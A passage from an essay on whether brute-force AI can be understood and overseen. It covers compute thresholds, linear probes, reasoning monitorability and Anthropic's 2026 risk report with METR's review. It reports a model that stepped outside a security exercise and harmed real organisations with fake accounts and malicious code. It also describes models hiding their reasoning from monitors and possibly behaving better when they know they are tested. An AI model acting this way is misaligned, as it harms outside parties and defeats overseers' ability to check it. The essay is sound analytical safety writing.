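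Some laws already use training compute to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the earlier hypothetical example, the crude method would use a thousand times that amount, while the good design would only just reach it.

Yudkowsky had little faith in such controls in 2008. He wrote that yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop, and that only a lack of knowledge keeps people from danger, not the need for "large visible installations" like those used to enrich uranium. He wouldn't have opposed a law against supercomputers, since he didn't expect the builders of a Friendly AI to need them. So far, he has been wrong about the installations. Data centres like Colossus 2 are easy to see, and the companies that train the leading models are well known.

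But needing so many chips gives protection for only a limited time. Suppose a dangerous system first needs all of Colossus 2's 1.1 million chips, and the compute required then halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models. After five years, builders could train the same system in the same time on about 6,000 chips, and after ten years on about 34, even if chips didn't improve. Some of the measured efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, so the compute required may fall more slowly.

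If the cluster that trained a model can run a million copies of it, a thief would need only a tiny fraction of that much hardware to run one stolen copy. Regulators therefore have their best chance to intervene before and during the first training run. Even then, an inspector cannot tell what the network will do by finding the building and measuring its electricity use.

### Would anyone understand a designed AI better?

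Bostrom compares brute-force AI with an AI whose designers have made it understandable. He uses the same comparison to argue against brain emulation. Supporters of emulation say it would be safer because people know how humans behave. He replies that people know less about how modified emulations would behave, while careful designers could make an AI easy to understand. Nobody has built a general AI from theory, so there is no example to show whether designers could do this.

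*MIRI's Approach*, an essay about the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, illustrates how much theory is missing. In its example, a programmer has a Jupiter-sized computer connected to the Internet and robotic factories, and wants to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Even with that much computing power, nobody would know how to write the program. The rules of chess define a win, but people can't yet specify how this program should recognise diamond in whatever model of the world it forms.

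*MIRI's Approach* uses the problem to argue for developing theory first. It also compares AI to engineering in a world without probability theory, where engineers couldn't state the limits of their programs' errors or identify what the programs couldn't learn. It concedes that these engineers could probably have got far with improvised substitutes. Language models were developed in much this way.

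Narrow systems partly support the claim that design brings understanding. Deep Blue's engineers could explain every number in their program. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes how engineers use proofs to check a chip with 155 million transistors, which they can't correct once it has been sold. A person chooses the intermediate steps of a proof, one program fills them in, and a simpler program verifies the result. He hoped that an AI might one day check changes to its own code this way. Machines have since taken over much of this work, as the formal proofs of 2026 show.

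However, a proof shows only that a system meets its specification. Engineers can specify exactly what a multiplication circuit should do, but nobody can do that for "don't harm people". Yudkowsky himself separated technical failure, in which an AI doesn't work as its makers expect, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. In his example, programmers make an AI impose their favourite political system because they believe it will make people happy. Because the AI was told to impose the system, not to make people happy, it won't reconsider if people turn out to be miserable. Good design could prevent much technical failure, but the builders could still build the wrong thing.

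A designed AI might also be less transparent than its supporters expect. If Hanson is right that intelligence is largely a mass of details, a hand-built mind would be an enormous program, and large programs often surprise the people who wrote them. Each part would still have a known purpose, which would help when something goes wrong. How much it would help depends on whether intelligence follows compact principles, as Yudkowsky believes.

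### Reading the network

Interpretability research tries to recover some of this understanding after training by studying a model's internal workings. *Loss of Oversight*, written for the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, assessed the main methods using 25 expert interviews. It found that companies were starting to use simple techniques in some products. Researchers were trying more advanced ones in audits, but those weren't yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

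A linear probe is one of the simple techniques. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. Researchers record these lists while the model writes statements they know to be true or false. They then choose weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, that make this score high for false statements and low for true ones:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant that sets the dividing line. The calculation takes very little compute compared with running the model, so a company can apply it to every conversation.

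A good probe shows that a model contains information about some property, which is more than the builders of a network could say in 2008. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes too, as Transluce did when it corrected the comparison of 9.11 with 9.9. A probe can also repeat the mistake in the tank story. If researchers train it on false statements that they told the model to make, the probe may learn to detect the instruction and miss lies that the model tells without one.

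Most importantly, researchers use these methods to look for things somebody has already thought of. They can find a particular fact, habit or deception, but no existing method can show that a large network has no dangerous tendencies.

### Reading its reasoning

Developers have also had a simpler source of evidence in the steps that reasoning models write out, usually in ordinary language. People or other models can read these steps without a theory of how the network works. A network with 100 layers can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces its next token, so a longer calculation has to pass through the text. For some years, this made crude systems easier to monitor than their internal workings would suggest.

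This advantage is shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI review another's actions and written reasoning, so that the reviewer can stop an agent before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models before release and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

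Some of this decline may be a direct result of progress, because a network that can do more work before each token needs to write down less of its reasoning. If so, the scaling that makes a brute-force system more capable also removes one of the best ways to check it. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

Anthropic can inspect every number in its models, but one incident shows that their behaviour can still be hard to explain, even afterwards. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with real Internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's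 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models knew they were being evaluated. Better training should also improve behaviour in ordinary use, but awareness of a test might not.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's August report is the most detailed argument from such evidence that a set of crude systems is safe enough to use. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have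 gone unnoticed. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining problems.

Anthropic combines four kinds of evidence to assess whether its models have unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of them. On its own, each of the first three shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason.

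Suppose three checks would each miss a hidden problem 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. But if they all fail in the same cases, because the model recognises that it is being tested, all three will miss it 20 per cent of the time, and the second and third checks add nothing. Anthropic lists the model's undetected awareness of being tested as another limitation of its argument. A civil engineer can calculate the load on a bridge without relying on a test with lorries, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a language model.

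In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those tests. Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. This suggests that the companies could see a problem but couldn't simply correct it in the network.

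Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

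Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought its evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise describes the review as accepting the conclusion but questioning the method.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models still had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. This supports Yudkowsky's 2008 claim more directly than any of the experiments. Anthropic had used a lot of compute to make its models capable and had studied them more closely than almost any earlier AI, but the best reason to think they were safe was still that there were things they couldn't do. Further scaling will weaken that reason unless methods for understanding the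 models also improve.
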